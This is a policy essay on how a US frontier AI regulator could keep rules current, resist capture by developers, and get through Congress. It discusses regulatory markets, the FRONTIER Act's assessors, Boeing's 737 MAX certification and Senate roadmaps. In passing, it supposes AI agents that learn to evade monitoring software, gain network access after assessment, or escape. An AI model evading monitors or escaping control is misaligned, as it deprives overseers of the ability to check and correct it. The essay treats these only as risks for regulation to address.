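The FRONTIER Act uses both methods, but it loses much of the benefit by applying its revenue and spending tests only to companies that have trained or begun to train a model above the compute threshold. A company that spent $20 billion on many smaller models would have no obligations under the bill. Congress could fix this by covering any company that meets either the compute test or the financial tests.

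### Rules that need less rewriting

A regulator can also avoid revising rules by stating the result a company must achieve and letting it choose the method. The older reactor rules prescribe many of the details, but Part 53 moves toward this approach. Applicants propose measures of a reactor's overall risk and show how their design meets them (Campbell 2026, *Navigating Nuclear*).

The FRONTIER Act's requirement that a model's benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk also specifies an outcome. It would never need a new numerical threshold, but assessors have no reliable way to measure compliance. Nuclear engineers, by contrast, can at least estimate the radiation dose at a plant's boundary and the chance that a pump will fail.

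Agencies can also require companies to follow a technical standard that specialists write and update. However, federal publishing rules let an agency adopt only a particular edition. When the specialists improve the standard, the agency must amend its own rule or keep enforcing the old edition. Some workplace safety rules still cite standards from the 1960s. The FRONTIER Act avoids this by having companies draw on "widely-accepted" practices without naming an edition. That lets the requirement change with the field, but companies help decide what is widely accepted.

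Sunset clauses end a law or rule on a fixed date unless someone renews it. They force officials or Congress to reconsider their assumptions, but they can also end a useful program by accident. In July 2023, a federal program that checked chemical plants' defenses against terrorists lapsed because the Senate didn't pass an extension that the House had approved almost unanimously. If an AI law expired this way, developers' duties could disappear while the danger was growing. It would be safer to set an expiry date for a particular threshold or test and let the agency's basic powers continue.

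An agency can act faster by issuing an interim final rule, which takes effect at once, with public comment afterward. It must usually show "good cause" for skipping the normal procedure, and courts have held that a tight deadline alone isn't enough. Even so, GAO found that agencies issued about 35% of major rules between 2003 and 2010 without first proposing them. They often asked for comments later but did not always respond to them.

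McGarity warned that interim rules tend to become permanent, because nothing forces the agency to write the final version. An agency that skips public comment also loses useful corrections. According to National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026), the NRC proposed to restrict who could represent people in its license hearings, then dropped the limits on nonlawyers after the public commented. Congress could make any interim rule from an AI agency expire after a year unless the agency has answered the comments and published a final version.

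### Regulatory markets

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed a larger change in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). The government would set the required outcomes and license private companies to regulate AI developers. Each developer would have to hire one of these regulators, which would write detailed requirements and check compliance. The regulators would compete to find cheaper and better methods, and the government would withdraw a regulator's license if its clients failed to achieve the required outcomes.

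For example, the government might require that no AI agent access an outside computer without permission. One private regulator might require isolated test networks, while another might use software to monitor every action. If agents learned to evade the software, the second regulator could change its requirements that week, without a federal rulemaking.

The FRONTIER Act borrows part of this design by letting IVOs choose their own methods. But IVOs could only recommend changes, whereas Hadfield and Clark's private regulators could impose requirements. The under secretary's rules would have to provide for expert panels on particular catastrophic risks to advise on granting and revoking IVO licenses.

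Competition may also reward leniency. Before the 2008 financial crisis, credit rating agencies gave high ratings to risky mortgage securities while being paid by the securities' issuers. Because there are only a handful of very large AI developers, a private regulator that lost one client could lose much of its income. The government would need officials who can measure outcomes themselves to notice a private regulator's poor work before a disaster exposed it. Regulatory markets therefore produce detailed requirements faster, but they don't solve the problem of measuring outcomes, which also weakens duties stated as outcomes.

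### Whether Congress could do better

The pace of AI can also be an argument for an agency, as it was for Senator Peter Welch in 2023, because Congress is often slower than agencies are. It passed the main federal law on toxic chemicals in 1976 and didn't thoroughly revise it until 2016, so even a four-year rulemaking is quick by comparison. An agency can also change its tests, issue an order or attach a condition to one company's license without writing a general rule.

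Some agencies now rely heavily on these quicker methods. McGarity told the senators that federal car safety officials had largely stopped writing rules unless a statute required them and concentrated on recalls instead. These methods let an agency react to a new danger, but companies get less warning of what the law requires and the public has no chance to comment.

Agencies have sometimes written rules quickly. Pierce cites a board that Congress created in 1852 to prevent steamboat explosions. The board had to give reasons for its decisions, but Congress imposed no other procedures and courts could not review its work. Within five years, it had taken the steps needed to make explosions less common. An AI agency with the same freedom could probably keep up with the technology much better. But its mistakes would be harder to correct, and a developer that lost its license because of a political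 dispute could not challenge the decision in court.

The case for a standing agency is strongest for matters that change every few months, such as which tests reveal a dangerous capability. It is weaker for duties that stay useful as the technology changes, such as protecting model weights from theft and reporting an AI agent's escape. Both were sensible requirements in 2023 and still were in 2026, so Congress could write them into a statute and leave the agency to revise the tests.

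## Guarding against capture by the regulated companies

An agency that keeps revising its tests has to talk constantly to the companies that build the models, because those companies know the most about the models. That contact also gives the companies chances to steer the agency, as Josh Hawley warned in 2023. People usually call this regulatory capture, a term they apply to everything from bribery to ordinary lobbying.

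### From Stigler to a stricter test

The Chicago economist George Stigler gave the classic account of regulatory capture in a 1971 article. He argued that industries generally acquire regulation and that it is "designed and operated primarily" for their benefit. ProMarket (2021) explains that a few producers each have a lot to gain from a favorable rule, so they organize to lobby, finance campaigns and reward helpful politicians with jobs. Consumers usually lose because they are unorganized and don't know about the issue. Occupational licensing was one of Stigler's main examples, since people who already hold licenses benefit when newcomers can't get them. Carrigan and Coglianese note in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* that he never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in the article.

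Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, complain that scholars and journalists see capture almost everywhere. They ask anyone who alleges it to show three things:

- what the public interest requires, in terms that someone could dispute with evidence
- that policy moved away from the public interest and toward the industry's
- that the industry deliberately pushed for the change, effectively enough to have plausibly caused much of it

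A rule that happens to profit a company doesn't meet Carpenter and Moss's standard for capture, and neither does proof that the company had a motive. For example, scholars have often quoted an 1892 letter in which the lawyer Richard Olney advised a railroad president not to seek repeal of the law that created the first federal railroad commission. Olney predicted that the commission would come to see things as the railroads did. Carpenter and Moss point out that the letter proves only that he expected this. They admit that their standard may miss some real cases of capture.

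They also distinguish two kinds of capture that call for opposite remedies. In entry-barrier capture, the kind Stigler described, established companies use rules to keep rivals out. In corrosive capture, companies get rules weakened or left unenforced. Either can be mild enough that the public is still better off with the regulation than without it.

Moss and Carpenter argue in the same book that Stigler's model fits modern regulation poorly, partly because agencies that oversee a single industry have become much less common. A frontier AI agency would oversee a single industry of perhaps half a dozen companies, so Stigler's warning is more relevant to it than to most health and safety regulators.

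### Four routes to influence

Lobbying is the most visible form of industry influence. Companies meet legislators, comment on draft rules and give money to candidates. Some of this is useful, since officials who never consult the industry may write rules that companies can't follow.

Officials may also depend on a company for facts. If only the developer has tested a model for dangerous capabilities, it can mislead even an honest official by choosing which results to share. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that policymakers who recognize their own ignorance turn to the dominant technology companies, which have a stake in the answer.

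Capture through a shared outlook is harder to detect. Officials who move in the same circles as AI executives, or admire them, may start to see problems as the executives do. The law professor James Kwak calls this cultural capture. Carpenter and Moss count it as capture only if companies deliberately cultivated the outlook for their own benefit and the public was worse off as a result.

Finally, an official who hopes to work for a developer may avoid offending it. In 2018, Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found that American patent examiners granted more patents to firms that later hired them. However, in 2015, Ed deHaan and colleagues found that Securities and Exchange Commission lawyers who later joined private firms generally enforced the law more aggressively, perhaps because tough enforcement demonstrated their skill. A rule against changing jobs could therefore remove a reason to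 enforce the law aggressively as well as a reason to be lenient.

### What 17 interviews found

*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) is the most detailed study of these routes in American AI policy. In January and February 2024, Kevin Wei interviewed 17 experts anonymously online for 40 to 60 minutes each. They were current and former congressional staff, academics, and people at think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation, including a few in Europe. None then worked for a company that develops general-purpose AI. Wei asked what regulation should achieve and what companies wanted, then showed each expert a table of ways to influence policy and asked which mattered most. Two colleagues coded the transcripts independently.

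Experts said in 15 of the 17 interviews that companies influence policy through agenda-setting, meaning they shape which problems and solutions policymakers discuss. Direct advocacy came up in 13 interviews, influence through academics in 10, and companies' control of information in 9. Companies set the agenda partly by publishing their own safety policies, which legislators may use as a starting point. A former congressional staffer said that companies like to argue over technical details because they know more about them than anyone else in the room.

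Most of the experts did not think the industry had already captured American AI policy. They worried mainly about corrosive capture, in which the industry would obtain weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using regulation against competitors, and two of those doubted this was happening. One said that developers had not yet turned their models into successful businesses, a reason that is much weaker now. The other thought regulatory barriers hardly mattered when a training run costs billions of dollars.

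Seventeen interviews can show which kinds of influence informed people notice and how they think each one works, but not how often companies use a tactic or whether it changes policy. Wei and colleagues defend the sample size by noting that few people worked in the field and that researchers in similar studies stopped hearing new ideas after about as many interviews. But they found some of the experts through acquaintances, and a table they showed the experts may have prompted some answers. The experts also disagreed about the public interest, naming 14 different goals for regulation, so they had no common standard for judging whether capture had occurred.

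### The charge that incumbents want licenses

After Altman asked Congress for a licensing agency in May 2023, critics accused the leading companies of seeking rules that their rivals could not afford to follow. Clément Delangue, chief executive of Hugging Face, said that licenses to train models would concentrate power in fewer hands. In June, the investor Marc Andreessen wrote that some AI executives wanted a government-protected cartel. In October, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic of attempting regulatory capture. These critics had interests of their own, since Hugging Face hosts open models, Andreessen invests in startups and Meta was giving its models away.

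In October 2025, David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blamed it for state laws that he said were hurting startups. He also pointed to the company's hiring of Biden officials and its chief executive Dario Amodei's support for Kamala Harris, according to Tom's Hardware's *White House reportedly considers mandatory government vetting of AI models before release* (2026). Amodei replied a week later that startups were among Anthropic's most important customers, and that California's SB 53, which Anthropic had supported, exempts companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue from most of its requirements.

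Thresholds protect small companies well but medium-sized challengers only partly. Suppose that complying with the FRONTIER Act costs a developer $10 million a year. A company that just qualifies as a large frontier developer spends about $333 million a year on AI, so compliance would add 3% to its costs. For one that just qualifies as very large, it would add 0.3%. This disadvantage is unlikely to drive the smaller company out of business. A long wait for a license could hurt it more if it had no earlier model to sell in the meantime.

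The companies' record also counts against the charge that they want regulation to protect them from competitors. Google, Meta and OpenAI all opposed SB 1047, the stricter California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. Anthropic asked for changes that softened the bill, then said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Wei and colleagues report that companies that support regulation in public are often much less supportive in private. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) opposes a central regulator but finds that technology companies have rarely lobbied for protection from competitors in recent decades.

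A company that opposes a strict law may still want a mild one that suits it. Wei's former staffer suggested that large developers may want Congress to write their existing practices into law, because they would then spend almost nothing to comply while their competitors spent money catching up.

Sacks's accusation is unproven under Carpenter and Moss's test. Anthropic did lobby for state regulation, but Sacks did not show that SB 53 harms the public. The law also exempts most startups, so it seems poorly suited to keeping them out of the market.

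### Money in 2025 and 2026

The number of lobbyists working on AI in Washington more than doubled in 2023, and industry hired 85% of them, according to figures that Wei and colleagues cite. Spending has grown since. Tom's Hardware, citing the Washington Examiner, reports that Anthropic was spending $1.1 million a month on lobbying by late 2025. Judging by its federal filings, the company spent a little over $3 million in the whole year, so the monthly figure may be a quarterly one.

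Election spending is far larger. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) reports that the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and Mark Zuckerberg pledged tens of millions of dollars to super PACs, political groups that can raise and spend unlimited sums. One of these groups, Leading the Future, said it had raised $125 million in 2025. On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which wants stricter oversight of AI.

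The industry is therefore less united than the producers in Stigler's theory, which makes it harder for companies to capture an agency. But most of the known spending supports lighter rules, which fits the fear of corrosive capture better than the fear of licensing cartels.

Birhane and colleagues also counted 249 instances of 27 "capture mechanisms" in 100 news articles. Companies' efforts to frame the debate were among the most common, as were violations or contentious interpretations of existing law. They show how varied the tactics are but say they did not try to measure the extent of capture. For example, an executive who tells a reporter that regulation stifles innovation is trying to influence policy but may not succeed.

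Trump's postponement of his executive order in May 2026 is a stronger candidate for corrosive capture. It came hours after Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and Sacks reportedly spoke to him, and the version he later signed was weaker, shortening the government's early access to models. This sequence doesn't show that industry pressure caused the change or that the longer review would have served the public better.

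Other industries would lobby an AI agency too. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* lists education, health care, finance and law among the established interests that AI threatens. Lawyers, for instance, might press the agency to restrict software that drafts contracts. These industries would gain less from lobbying an agency confined to catastrophic risks than one that regulates every use of AI.

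### Boeing's inspectors

The FAA has too few engineers to check every part of a new airliner, so Congress lets it delegate some of the work to manufacturers. By the time of the 737 MAX, Boeing had a unit of about 1,500 employees who could certify parts of its planes on the FAA's behalf. About 45 FAA staff oversaw them. The FAA initially delegated 28 of the MAX's 87 certification plans. By November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91, according to the Transportation Department's inspector general.

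Boeing's 737 MAX had software called MCAS, which pushed the plane's nose down when a sensor indicated that it was pitching up too steeply. In 2016, Boeing made MCAS about four times as powerful at low speeds but still had it rely on one sensor at a time. The FAA officials responsible for pilot training did not know about the change, and they let Boeing leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. Faulty sensor readings triggered the software on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, and both planes crashed.

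A House committee later found that Boeing's inspectors, who worked on the government's behalf but were paid by the company, had conflicts of interest. In a 2016 company survey, 39% of those who answered said they had perceived possible undue pressure, and 29% feared consequences if they reported it.

The case only partly meets Carpenter and Moss's test. Manufacturers had lobbied for years for more delegation, and Congress expanded it again 24 days before the first crash, too late to affect the MAX's certification. However, Boeing admitted in 2021 that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS, which would have been unnecessary if Boeing had fully captured the agency. The FAA's more basic problem was that it had delegated so much of the work that it could no longer tell when it was missing something.

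In December 2020, Congress required the FAA to approve the people who do delegated work and barred the agency from delegating the review of certain new safety-critical features until it has checked the assumptions behind them.

### Assessors whom developers choose and pay

The FRONTIER Act's IVOs would be more independent than Boeing's inspectors were. They would be separate companies, and a manager could not hold back a bad report because the government would get it at the same time. Fathom, which developed the IVO model, says it takes no donations from corporations, including frontier developers, which is some evidence against the suspicion that the industry designed its own inspection system.

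The financial conflict remains, because a developer could replace an IVO that found too many faults. If an IVO had three clients of equal size, losing one would cost it a third of its income. The House bill has useful rules for the outside firms that audit compliance each year: neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's pay may not depend on its findings. The bill doesn't apply either rule to IVOs, whose judgments matter more. It requires the under secretary to write conflict-of-interest rules for IVOs, and an IVO's lead assessor to certify that it has no conflicts.

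Under the bill, an IVO could also fail to notice a change, as the FAA did. Developers must give an IVO information "upon request," but the bill doesn't expressly require them to report when they make a model more powerful. If a developer gave an agent access to its internal network two months after an assessment, the IVO might not know to ask about it. Congress could require developers to report such changes within a few days.

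The under secretary may order a new assessment to check an IVO's findings, which could catch some of these failures. That power would be most useful if a different IVO did the new assessment and the under secretary's own staff could judge which was right. The American AI Security Act and Senator Warner's frontier bill avoid the problem of paid assessors by giving the NSA access to the models. Under both bills, officials would still depend on what developers tell them about work before release.

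### Which safeguards would help

Several proposals include protections against capture, though none has them all. The Center for AI Policy's model bill has some of the strongest, but it was never introduced in Congress.

| Safeguard | Where it appears |
|---|---|
| Someone other than the developer picks the assessor | Trahan's November outline, but not the July FRONTIER Act |
| Developers pay assessors through a common fund | Not in the FRONTIER Act |
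| Officials must wait before moving between government and industry | The Center's model bill, but not the FRONTIER Act |
| The public can read decisions or assessments | The FRONTIER Act, with redactions |
| An official represents the public | The Center's model bill |
| A watchdog reviews the system | The FRONTIER Act, through the Government Accountability Office |

The best evidence for random assignment and pooled fees comes from India. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan ran an experiment on pollution audits at 473 factories in Gujarat and published the results in 2013. Factories normally chose and paid their own auditors, who often reported readings just below the legal limit. The researchers assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other technicians recheck some readings. In the second year they also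 paid bonuses for accuracy. These auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory had complied, and the factories polluted less.

The experiment can't show which change did the most good. Rechecking would also be harder for AI, because a second assessor can't measure the risk of a catastrophe the way a technician measures smoke. Random assignment might send an assessor with no biologists to a model whose main danger is biological. Officials would therefore have to choose at random among qualified assessors, and at first there might be only two or three. Pooled fees avoid that problem, since developers could pay into a fund in proportion to their size and the agency would pay the assessors from it.

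A cooling-off period weakens the inducement of a future job, but a long one, such as the three-year bar in the Center's model bill, would shrink an already tiny pool of recruits. A narrower rule might deter fewer of them. Since 2002, federal law has barred an accounting firm from auditing a public company if one of the company's top financial officers worked on its audit for the firm within the previous year. Congress could similarly bar an IVO from assessing a developer that had recently hired the IVO's lead assessor.

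Published decisions let rivals and researchers check whether an agency treats companies alike. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer would have 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of each IVO report. Federal or state attorneys general could challenge excessive redactions. But the government's copies would be exempt from public records requests, so a journalist could not use such a request to find out what a developer had removed.

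More than 25 organizations from the left and right, led by Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology, asked the White House in September to publish the 2026 review framework. Stan reports that officials had previewed the framework for selected companies and generally left out smaller and open-source developers. A large developer could therefore prepare its next model for the government's tests, while a smaller one had to guess what they required. This advantage would count as capture under Carpenter and Moss's test only if the large companies had asked for the secrecy, and the available evidence doesn't show that they did.

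A public advocate can argue for people who would never hire a lobbyist. Many states have an office that represents households when electric companies ask to raise their rates. An AI advocate would need its own budget and experts, and access to confidential test results. Congress would also have to make sure the office opened. It authorized an Office of Public Participation for federal energy regulation in 1978, but the office did not begin work until 2021.

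Inspectors general can find a captured or careless program, but they can't force an agency to fix it. In October 2015, three years before the first MAX crash, the Transportation Department's inspector general reported that the FAA lacked an effective way to staff and target its oversight of delegated work. The Government Accountability Office's yearly report on IVOs would have the same limitation, although it would go directly to the congressional committees that could change the law.

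### Compared with having no regulator

AI companies can influence policy even without a regulator. Under the September 2026 accord, they write their own controls and hire their own auditors. Without a formal procedure, a chief executive can also call the president, and the public may learn of it only from a leak. An agency would have to make its rules in public and defend them in court. Companies would still have better lawyers than their critics, but outsiders could at least see what the companies requested and what the agency granted.

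The damage capture could do depends on the agency's powers. If companies captured an office that only collects incident reports, the office might ignore the reports, leaving the public about where it is now. If they captured a licensing agency, it could approve their dangerous models and refuse safer ones from competitors. Customers might also trust a model because it had a government license. The case for pooled fees, published reasons and other safeguards is therefore strongest for the most powerful agencies.

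A weak federal agency could be worse than none if federal law preempts state laws. In the 1990s and early 2000s, two federal banking regulators ruled that state mortgage laws did not apply to the institutions they supervised. Carpenter and Moss cite these rulings as a plausible case of corrosive capture. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would displace the core of California's and New York's laws on frontier AI. If companies then persuaded the under secretary to write lenient rules, the public would have less protection than before Congress acted, and the states could not make up the difference.

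## Getting an agency through Congress

The dispute over whether federal law should displace state AI laws has also slowed the bills. Representative Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, said in September 2026 that he had not yet seen a serious AI bill come to the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). A bill that creates a regulator has to get through at least one committee in each chamber, then the full House and Senate, and then the president. Opponents can stop it at any of these stages.

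### From introduction to opening day

After a member introduces a bill, the chamber refers it to the committee that covers its subject. A House bill on several subjects may go to several committees, and the Speaker can give them deadlines. A committee can hold hearings, amend the bill in a session called a markup, and vote on whether to send it to the full chamber. The chair controls the agenda and decides which bills get a vote (The Rio Times, *US Democrats’ Committee Chairs Take Shape*, 2026), so a bill the chair dislikes usually goes no further.

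In the House, the Rules Committee normally sets the terms of debate, and the full House votes on those terms and then on the bill. These last stages can be quick. The Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act speeds up permits for energy and broadband projects and deals with the electricity costs of data centers. Crowell & Moring report that the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance it on November 9, 2026. *Senate Permitting Package Teed Up for House Floor Vote* (Neenan, 2026) reports that the Rules Committee approved it 8 to 5 on November 30. The House passed it the next day. Jim McGovern, the top Democrat on the Rules Committee, complained that leaders had skipped the usual hearings and markups for a very complicated bill. But senators had negotiated the text at length beforehand, and no frontier AI bill had reached that point.

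Most bills need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes to end debate, so a bill can pass the House easily and still fail in the Senate. In September, the House voted 417 to 3 for a bill on who pays for the grid upgrades that data centers need. Senate Democrats then blocked it on a 57–43 vote, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory* (2026). The Senate can pass certain budget bills with a simple majority, but its rules exclude provisions whose effect on the budget is merely incidental, which would probably rule out a licensing requirement.

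Congress needs a two-thirds vote in each chamber to override a presidential veto. An agency created by law still needs a separate appropriation, and Congress can't be certain that the money will be spent. Advocates' analysis suggests that the Trump administration is withholding science funds at several agencies, according to FedScoop's *House Democrats plot to make Trump’s science cuts ‘more difficult’*. Zoe Lofgren, the California Democrat in line to chair the House Science Committee, wants future bills to be "more prescriptive on how money is spent."

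### The committees with a claim to AI

Several committees already oversee part of the government's work on AI. Most of the chairs below are expected rather than confirmed.

| Committee | Likely chair from January 2027 | Connection to frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| House Science | Zoe Lofgren | Oversees NIST and its testing center, CAISI |
| House Energy and Commerce | Frank Pallone | Has the FRONTIER Act and oversees the FTC |
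| Senate Commerce | Maria Cantwell | Oversees NIST and the FTC |
| Senate Judiciary | Sheldon Whitehouse | Held the 2023 hearings on licensing |
| Senate Intelligence | Possibly Mark Warner | Oversees the NSA, which would test models under two of the bills |

A committee's influence depends largely on the agencies it oversees. Its members question the agencies' leaders, write the laws that govern them and, in the Senate, examine the president's nominees. If Congress moved CAISI into a stand-alone regulator overseen by another committee, the House Science Committee would lose much of its say over frontier AI. A bill that strengthens an existing department avoids most of this conflict between committees over oversight, which may be one reason senators moved toward the Commerce and Energy departments after 2023.

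Each committee can also argue that it has relevant knowledge that the others lack. In November 2026, the House Intelligence Committee was left out of interviews with Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about chips that had reached China. Jim Himes, the committee's top Democrat, said its regular intelligence briefings made it "uniquely positioned" to question Huang (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026, *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda*).

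Congressional committees can keep their authority when the government is reorganized, as many did over parts of the Department of Homeland Security after it opened. The 9/11 Commission found in 2004 that the department's leaders were appearing before 88 committees and subcommittees. The leaders of a small AI agency that answered to even a tenth as many would spend much of their time preparing testimony.

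### The Insight Forums and the 2024 roadmap

Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer tried to get around these divisions in 2023 by forming a working group with Martin Heinrich, a fellow Democrat, and the Republicans Mike Rounds and Todd Young. They began with three briefings for senators, including the first classified briefing for the whole Senate on AI alone. That fall they held nine closed meetings, called AI Insight Forums, where senators moderated discussions among more than 150 experts on subjects ranging from elections to national security.

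The guests at the first forum, on September 13, included Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg, union presidents and civil rights leaders. Schumer told reporters that everyone had raised a hand when he asked whether government should play a role in regulating AI. Musk told reporters that the industry needed a referee. The show of hands didn't settle who should regulate AI or what powers the regulator should have.

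The Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group published its conclusions in *Driving U.S. Innovation in Artificial Intelligence*, a 31-page roadmap, on May 15, 2024. Its most specific request was for federal spending on non-defense AI innovation to reach at least $32 billion a year as soon as possible. The senators also asked for funds for the AI Safety Institute, CAISI's predecessor, and supported a comprehensive federal privacy law.

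On frontier risks, the roadmap encouraged committees to consider rules based on what a model can do, and to use indirect measures where tests were inadequate. It asked them to work out when the law should require testing before release. It also urged companies not to release systems that failed to meet industry standards, but proposed no penalty for companies that did. The roadmap didn't recommend a new agency or license. It said that existing consumer protection and civil rights laws should apply to AI, and that committees should look for gaps in them.

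The senators recognized that AI did not fit within one committee's jurisdiction, but they left almost all the drafting to "the relevant committees." Schumer had explained this choice earlier that month: "We're not going to wait to have one huge comprehensive plan" (Miller, Lennett and Hendrix (2024), in *US Senate AI Working Group Releases Policy Roadmap*). Dividing the work could get popular measures passed sooner, but it gave no committee the job of designing a regulator.

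Young called the roadmap the most comprehensive and impactful set of bipartisan AI recommendations the legislative branch had ever issued, according to Ripon Advance's *Young, Rounds release AI policy roadmap*. Others pointed out how little regulation it contained. IAPP's *U.S. Senate AI working group releases roadmap* found "minimal calls for explicit guardrails," and lawyers at Covington wrote that the senators did not "even contemplate" a comprehensive AI law (Fechner, Shapanka and Klein, 2024, *Bipartisan Senate AI Roadmap Released*). Patrick Gaspard, president of the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, welcomed the agreement on privacy but said regulation was necessary and Congress had to go further.

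Two and a half years later, Senator John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, conceded that "there's a perception that we haven't done anything," according to an Associated Press report carried by WFTV. The roadmap shows what four senators from two parties could agree on in 2024, and it did not include a dedicated agency.

### How one draft became 11 bills

Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan tried to cover research funding, cybersecurity, school curricula, job training and the safety of the largest models in a single bill, the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft of June 2026. If they had introduced it whole, it could have gone to as many as eight House committees, Saxena reports, and a delay in any of them could have held up the rest.

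The sponsors divided most of the draft into 11 bills and sent each to the committee responsible for its subject. The bills assigned to House Science cleared that committee over the summer. According to Saxena's headline, all 11 cleared a committee, but the article describes referrals to several different committees. The safety provisions became the FRONTIER Act, which went to Energy and Commerce. Obernolte called the process "frustratingly slow." He hoped for a hearing in November and thought the House might combine the pieces into one bill for a vote in December.

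Splitting the draft let the less disputed parts move ahead but weakened the sponsors' bargaining position, because members who wanted the research money no longer had to accept safety rules to get it. Recombining the bills would restore the sponsors' leverage, but only if they still agreed on the safety rules.

By mid-November, the FRONTIER Act had gained 11 cosponsors from both parties, but Obernolte had not signed on to Trahan's stricter revision. The House therefore apparently had no agreed safety text to combine with the other bills. With the session due to end on January 3, the annual defense bill was the most likely vehicle for any AI measure. Lau and colleagues report that leaders of both parties supported using it to restrict chip exports to China, a much narrower subject than oversight of frontier developers.

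### The fight over a select committee

In the new Congress, Democrats will have at least 259 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats. They can schedule hearings and votes on AI, but they will need at least four Republicans to reach 60 votes in the Senate. To override a veto, they would need 11 Republican senators and, if every member voted, about 31 Republican representatives.

Some Democrats want to start with a select committee, a temporary panel whose members come from across a chamber. Representatives Ted Lieu and Bill Foster discussed one with Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, in early September, according to a Wall Street Journal article that Hindustan Times republished as *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat*. Senators Ruben Gallego and Ben Ray Luján each requested a Senate panel that month. Luján wrote that AI "does not fit neatly within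 a single policy lane" but promised that his committee would complement existing ones rather than displace them (Keith (2026), in *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI*).

Hickenlooper took up the idea in November, when Schumer and Chris Van Hollen were competing to lead the Senate Democrats. He withheld his endorsement and asked both for a "day one plan" on AI. Van Hollen supported a joint House-Senate committee. The Center for American Progress's *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance* also argues for one, citing the danger that AI systems could automate AI research.

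Committee leaders were less enthusiastic. Ted Cruz, the outgoing Republican chair of Senate Commerce, said that taking AI away from his committee and others "makes no sense." Ron Wyden, who is about to chair Finance, wanted to see the details, and Bernie Sanders, the likely chair of the committee on health and labor, did not commit himself. In the House, some incoming chairs lobbied against a select panel to protect their jurisdictions, according to a Semafor report that Lau and colleagues cite.

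Senate Democrats re-elected Schumer on December 1. He had not taken a position on a select committee, but his spokeswoman said he was developing an "ambitious AI agenda" with the incoming chairs. That sounds closer to his 2024 approach than to Hickenlooper's.

A select committee's usefulness would depend on whether it could write legislation. In 2007, Speaker Nancy Pelosi created one on climate change. John Dingell, who chaired Energy and Commerce, objected, and the new panel got no power to approve bills. It held hearings for four years, while the main climate bill went through Energy and Commerce. In June 2002, the House created a nine-member select committee to assemble the homeland security bill. Twelve standing committees had a few weeks to send it recommendations, and the House passed the bill in late July. Luján's committee would hold hearings and recommend policies, so it would resemble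 the climate panel and might produce little more than another roadmap.

### What the public has said

In an NBC News exit poll in November 2026, 56% of voters called AI and data centers a "crucial or major factor" in choosing a candidate for Congress, as Crowell & Moring note. The figure was 65% among Democrats and 39% among Republicans, according to MeriTalk's *Democrats Eye Stronger AI Oversight in 120th Congress*. The question did not cover what voters wanted Congress to do. It also combined AI with data centers, so the figures include people who were concerned only about their electricity bills. Voters passed more than 40 ballot measures restricting data centers in the same election, which suggests that there were many such people.

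The University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation asked more directly about an agency in 2024. Registered voters read a short briefing and arguments for and against each proposal before answering. About 74% favored a new federal agency to enforce AI regulations and oversee the technology's development, including 68% of Republicans and 81% of Democrats. These results are better evidence of informed opinion than a quick telephone poll, but few voters will read such a briefing. The program also did not ask respondents to choose between a new agency and a stronger Commerce Department.

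Support for a new agency can depend on whether a poll also offers the option of improving existing ones. In the 1970s, when Congress was considering an agency to represent consumers, polls found more support than opposition. The Business Roundtable, a corporate lobby, then commissioned a poll that asked whether people wanted an additional agency or preferred to make the existing ones more effective, and a large majority chose the existing ones. A pollster could probably get a similar answer about AI today. Public opinion therefore gives Congress good reason to regulate AI, but little guidance on whether a new agency or an existing one should do it.

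### Rival explanations for inaction

The committee system explains only part of the delay. One draft could have needed the approval of eight House committees, and chairs have resisted a shared panel. But the FRONTIER Act went to Energy and Commerce, which describes its jurisdiction as the broadest of any authorizing committee in Congress, and the bill still hadn't reached the floor by December.

Low urgency better explains the period before 2026. The House task force report of December 2024 is 273 pages long, but the word "catastrophic" appears only once, in a footnote, according to the Center for AI Policy's *How Congress Dropped the Ball on AI Safety*. The center was campaigning for a licensing agency, but its word count is easy to check. The task force also said it would be "unreasonable" to expect immediate action from Congress, according to Fox News' *House AI task force says 'unreasonable'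 to expect immediate congressional action*.

In 2026, Anthropic's Mythos model, the Hugging Face attack and a departing Anthropic researcher's public warning shifted opinion in Congress toward regulating AI. *Action, not vacation* (Stan, 2026) reports that 107 House Democrats asked Speaker Mike Johnson on September 16 to cancel a recess and vote on AI safeguards. Cruz, who had long favored light regulation, called AI "scary stuff" on television and was discussing a bill with Amy Klobuchar that would require developers to test models with government experts. But Congress had only a few working weeks left before the election, and the Senate talks stalled in September.

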